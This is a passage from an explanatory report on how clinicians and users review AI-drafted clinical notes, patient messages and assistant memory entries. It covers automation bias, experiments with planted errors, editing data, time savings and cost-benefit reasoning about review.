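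Review before storage also lets the reviewer correct an error while there is only one copy. Deleting an invented "Chest clear on listening" from a draft takes a second. Once the line has reached a referral letter and another hospital's file, someone has to find every copy. But errors the reviewer misses go into the record with a doctor's signature under them, and later readers may trust them more because of it.

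Reviewers also forget. A quarter of the ratings in Taylor and colleagues' study came more than 21 hours after the appointment. A scribe can shorten this delay by making the note easier to start. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, clinicians who used AI drafts finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted or kept for observation, and 6.0 hours earlier for patients they sent home.

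A clinician who no longer remembers a detail may be able to check the recording, but only for a limited time. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe whose vendor deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days.

### An experiment with errors planted in drafts

Researchers can measure what reviewers catch by giving them drafts with known errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, rather than clinical notes. Four of the replies contained a serious error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

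At least 65% of the doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient portal messages missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected all of them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

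Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as a sign of careful review would have been wrong about those drafts.

The doctors in the experiment had to judge whether medical advice was sound, whereas a doctor reviewing her own clinical note can compare it with an appointment she remembers. None of the planted errors was an invented event. All the doctors worked from an AI draft, so the experiment does not show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own replies.

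The experiment was also small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patients were involved. However, four faulty drafts in 18 is a high rate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention may have dropped because most drafts were fine, and it could drop further when errors are rarer.

A similar experiment with notes would show how often physicians miss errors when they review drafts. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. If the same share applied to all 7,545 drafts in the trial, about 400 contained one. About 270 of those drafts would have entered patients' records uncorrected if physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, as in the message experiment, and about 40 if they missed one in ten. The 5.3% figure comes from a survey in which physicians were asked specifically about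 errors, so it does not show what they would have noticed in an ordinary review.

In the vendor study by Bergman and colleagues, described earlier, unaided clinicians reported errors in only about a quarter as many notes as an automated reviewer did. The clinicians may have missed many errors, but the automated reviewer may also have raised false alarms.

### Why people miss errors in a finished draft

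Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Raka and colleagues explain why a finished note encourages it. To write a note, a doctor has to recall the appointment, decide what matters and put it in order. A fluent draft comes with this work done, so the doctor can read it and agree without doing the same. People also tend to learn information better when they produce it than when they only read it.

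In Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that anyone would read the 50th note carefully after 49 perfect ones. He also recalls that typing a note used to remind him of questions he had forgotten to ask, such as whether the patient had a pet.

If reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare, a more accurate product would improve the final record less than buyers expect. Suppose one scribe makes a serious error in 10% of its drafts and doctors catch half of them, so 5% of signed notes contain one. A better scribe makes a serious error in only 4% of its drafts, but doctors trust it more and catch only a tenth of them, so 3.6% of signed notes contain one. In this invented example, the rate of serious errors falls by 60% in drafts but by only 28% in signed notes.

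Reviewers also have to catch omissions, which are the hardest errors to see because the reviewer has to remember what is missing. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven scribes on eight simulated consultations and found that omissions made up 83.8% of all errors. Four doctors rated the errors by severity and placed 18.8% of hallucinations, but only 5.3% of omissions, in the two most severe categories. Omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the severe errors.

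Doctors might review notes better if they wrote down the diagnosis, the medicines and the examination findings from memory before opening the draft, then compared the list with the note. This would restore some of the recall that the scribe removes, but the scribe would save less time. The studies discussed here did not test this routine.

Raka and colleagues propose training doctors with simulated appointments and planted errors that become harder to find. Trainees would rate their confidence in their review, then see how many errors they had caught. Inexperienced doctors matter here because they may rely on scribes more than senior doctors do. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, trainees produced 185 of the 248 notes.

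### How much clinicians edit

Studies of AI scribes in everyday use usually count changes to the draft. Taylor et al. and Harvey et al. did this in American clinics, and *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* covers a European health system.

| Study | Notes left unedited | Typical amount of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 14.9% | Median of 9.0% of words changed |
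| Harvey and colleagues | 21.1% | Less than a quarter of the note, in 83.6% of notes |
| *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* | 41% to 42% | Median of 93 seconds, among notes with edits |

An unedited note may be accurate, or the clinician may not have read it. The figures also come from different methods. Harvey and colleagues relied on clinicians' own reports, while the other two used data recorded by software.

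Edits are just as hard to interpret. In Taylor and colleagues' study, about 85% of notes had at least one edit, but the physicians reported a problem in only about a third of the notes they rated. The two figures cover different sets of notes, but they suggest that many edits were unrelated to errors. Among physicians who used the same product, the average share of its words that each one changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in writing style and specialty would explain such a range more easily than differences in the number of errors.

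Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians and sorted the changes into 713 groups. Forty per cent of the groups concerned tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medicines. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. Other edits removed symptoms that the appointment did not seem to support, or changed "due to" to "likely due to".

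This is good evidence that some clinicians read drafts closely and correct facts as well as style. However, Guo and colleagues included only notes that clinicians had edited, and they looked for changes, not remaining errors. A note with one corrected dose and two uncorrected fabrications would appear in their data as a successful correction.

Deletions are a better indication of whether reviewers remove fabrications, because an invented statement stays in the note unless someone deletes or replaces it. In the emergency department study, reviewers added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted a median of zero, so they removed no fabrications from at least half the notes. Nobody checked the drafts against recordings, so it is unclear how many fabrications the drafts contained.

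Clinicians in the European study did not clearly edit less as they gained experience. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds during the first two months of use and 84.5 seconds afterwards, while the share of notes without recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. But if most edits add detail or adjust style, clinicians could keep editing at the same rate while paying less attention to errors.

Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring how many notes clinicians leave unedited, as an early sign of declining vigilance. A hospital could learn more by occasionally planting an error in a draft and checking whether the reviewer removes it. A safeguard would need to restore the correct text before the note is filed. The Utah sheriff's office that tested such a feature in police reports found it necessary, but the planted errors were obvious. Catching an obvious error shows that an officer read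 the report, but not that they checked it against what happened.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), is the best test of how much time AI scribes save doctors overall. It assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

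Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, which could easily be chance, since the confidence interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. Doctors in both scribe groups reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

These averages may understate the benefit of each AI draft, because doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their appointments. If all of Nabla's saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, the saving for those visits would be about 32%. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* estimates a similar saving of 28%, or 73 seconds per patient, after adjusting for differences between patients and doctors.

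Other results are less favourable. In the network of emergency departments, 164 clinicians wrote some notes with AI and some without, and spent about the same time actively editing both (a median of 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without). *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which scribes moderately reduced documentation workload, but the results varied widely and most of the studies were of low quality.

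Checking therefore does not always use up the time saved. But these studies measured total time spent on notes and did not separate careful checking from other work, so a doctor who signed a draft without reading it would appear to save a lot of time.

More checking could use up much of the time saved. In the single emergency department with 248 notes, reading all the AI-written text once would take an estimated 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds per note. One additional reading would take more than half of a 73-second saving, and comparing the note with a recording would take much longer. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. According to Medical Economics, the doctors in the randomized trial who received Nabla had previously spent 4.5 minutes writing a whole note. The settings were different, but thorough editing could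 plausibly take as long as writing.

Reviewers also spend time on drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages received no response. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, which also shows that people do not accept all machine output. Errors in drafts can also take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 146,000 patient conversations.

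Clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to how much time they save. In Harvey and colleagues' study, the share of clinicians who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. But software logs for the most frequent users showed their after-hours work fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The survey covered more people than the logs, but the gap is still large. The study also relied on clinicians to assess accuracy. They rated 86.6% of notes 4 or 5 out of 5, but they may have misjudged accuracy too if they misjudged their time.

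### What a signature adds

A signature gives a patient or a court a named person to question, and gives that person a reason to read the note. Meijer and de Jong say that clinicians remain fully responsible for what they sign. According to Medical Economics, the US agency that runs Medicare requires hospitals and other providers to keep accurate medical records, and Texas requires clinicians to verify AI-generated documentation.

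Nobody has shown how much a duty to review notes improves their accuracy. Wachter says that UCSF, where 70% of doctors use an AI scribe, has no technical mechanism to ensure that a doctor has read a note before signing it. Most vendors' contracts require the doctor to approve all output and include broad disclaimers of liability. These terms can shift much of the legal risk to the doctor, even though the vendor controls how often the software makes errors and the doctor controls only how carefully they read the notes.

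That arrangement weakens the vendor's incentive to improve the product. A hospital could restore some of that incentive by writing a maximum error rate into the contract, along with a published method for measuring it. The hospital could also keep each draft with the signed version, so that an auditor could tell which errors came from the software and which from the doctor. Auditors cannot make this comparison with Draft One, the police product described earlier, because it does not keep its original drafts.

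### Choosing what to review

A person does not have to review everything with the same care. The table compares five approaches.

| What a person reviews | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | Nothing enters the store unseen | Attention falls as the volume grows |
| High-risk fields | Effort goes where errors are most dangerous | Errors elsewhere get through |
| Items that software flags | There is much less to read | Errors without a flag get less attention |
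| A random sample | It measures the error rate | Most errors get through |
| Entries about oneself | The reviewer knows the facts | Most people cannot check clinical findings |

**High-risk fields.** A doctor who checked only allergies and medicines would see at most 18% of the verified findings in Fox and colleagues' audit. Checking the patient's name and sex as well would raise this to about 33%. Examination findings are also worth checking, because invented ones can be dangerous and the doctor is the best person to confirm them.

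Draper and colleagues suggest that clinicians pay particular attention to medicines, missing psychosocial details and plausible-sounding additions. Only medicines have an obvious field to check, because psychosocial details could belong in several places and an invented diagnosis could appear anywhere.

Fixed fields make omissions easier to notice, because a blank beside "Allergies" is easy to see. But headings also seem to lead some models to invent content, so the software would have to leave a field empty, or write "not discussed", when the conversation contained nothing to put there.

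When errors are rare, most of the software's flags can be false, as calculated earlier, and reviewers may start to dismiss them. Flags work better when each one shows the passage the software compared with the statement, because the reviewer can then reject a false alarm in seconds. The doctor still has to watch for speech recognition errors, which software that checks the note against the transcript will miss.

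**Random samples.** Sampling protects few individual patients, but it can reveal that a product has become worse after an update. If a share *p* of notes contains a serious error and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, the chance of finding at least one in *m* notes is

1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)^*m*

If 1% of notes contain an error, a reviewer who catches every error has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 notes. If the reviewer catches only a third of the errors, the chance falls to 63%. An auditor who reviews a small sample can spend several minutes on each note and listen to the recording, so they should catch more errors than a doctor checking notes between appointments.

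The person a note describes can catch errors in it. The woman in the invented telephone consultation could have told her doctor that it was her mother who had asthma. If he had read the medicines back to her and asked her to fetch the packet, they would have found that she takes 20 mg of lisinopril. Comparing the note with the recording would not have revealed the dose.

A patient can check their own history, medicines and plans, but may not know what "chest clear on listening" means. People can also have reasons to dispute a true statement. A parent might reject a social worker's accurate record of a missed visit, or a suspect an accurate police report. In those settings, the file could record the person's objection without letting them delete the statement.

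Reading a few facts back at the end of an appointment would catch errors while both people still remember what they said. It would take perhaps half a minute, but the studies discussed here did not measure how many errors it would prevent.

### Approving an assistant's memories

Users are unusually good at reviewing memory entries about themselves. The woman in the example knows she has no dog without checking a transcript. An assistant can involve her at three points, and the table shows what would happen to the false entry at each one.

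| Design | If she reads the message or list | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before saving | She rejects the entry and it never enters the store | The outcome depends on whether silence counts as approval |
| Save, then notify | She deletes the entry, perhaps after the assistant has used it | The entry stays |
| Save silently | She finds the entry only if she opens her list of memories | The entry stays |

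Asking the user to approve each entry before it is stored gives the best protection when there are few entries. The 65 people in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 ChatGPT memories each. At five seconds per entry, each person could approve theirs in less than three minutes. In the HaluMem test, MemOS stored about 3,600 entries for each simulated user, which would take about five hours to approve. Real users would probably start accepting everything long before they finished, so their approvals would be weak evidence that the entries were accurate.

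The assistant also needs a rule for what to do when the user doesn't respond. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' study, users left about a quarter of ChatGPT's proposals unanswered. Those proposals were suggestions about tasks, not requests to save a memory, but people may ignore both in similar ways. If the assistant treats silence as approval, it will store the false dog entry with a record that the user confirmed it. Treating silence as refusal avoids this, but loses true entries that the user never got round to confirming.

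The assistant could limit its questions to doubtful or sensitive entries. In Dash and colleagues' study, only about three entries per person had weak support or none. Reviewing three entries would be a small burden, but the software would first have to identify them, and if the gate wrongly accepted the dog entry, the person would never review it.

The wording of the question would matter too. "Save this to memory?" invites a quick yes, while "I assumed that you have a dog. Is that right?" shows the user the claim and that it came from the assistant. Notifications could use the same wording, and would work best if the assistant held back a new entry until the user had seen the notification, or at least did not base other entries on it until then.

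### When review is worth its cost

Suppose that an entry has a probability *p* of containing a harmful error and that a reviewer would catch the error with probability *d*. Let *H* be the harm that a caught error would have caused, expressed as time, and let *c* be the time that the review takes. Review then saves more than it costs if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

For a clinical note, *p* could be 5.3%, the share of drafts in which physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study found a potentially serious error. If a reading takes 45 seconds and catches a third of these errors, review is worthwhile when the average serious error would take at least 42 minutes to deal with. A wrong instruction to take aspirin could easily take longer than that in extra appointments and treatment, even before counting the patient's suffering. Reviewing clinical notes can therefore be worthwhile even if doctors miss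 most errors, although it would be a weak safeguard on its own.

The result depends heavily on what the reviewer can remember or look up. Suppose the doctor opens the draft a week later, has no recording and catches only 5% of serious errors. The average error would then have to waste almost five hours to justify the same reading. A hospital could improve accuracy more by having doctors review notes on the same day, with the transcript beside the draft, than by only requiring them to sign eventually.

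Dash and colleagues classed 4% of the ChatGPT memory entries in their study as unsupported or contradicted. At that rate, if confirming an entry takes the user five seconds and they would catch 90% of false ones, asking is worthwhile when a false entry would waste more than about two minutes of their time. Wrongly recording that someone likes Nirvana would probably waste less, so an assistant could save musical tastes without asking. It should still ask about allergies, because an error there could do far more harm.

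The harm also depends on whether someone can undo the error later. If the assistant keeps provenance links and the user can delete an entry along with everything derived from it, a mistake about a dog leads only to a bad suggestion and one complaint from the user. But deleting a false suicide warning from a social work file does not reverse a care decision that staff have already made, so the social worker should check the wording of that kind of statement against the conversation before it enters the file.
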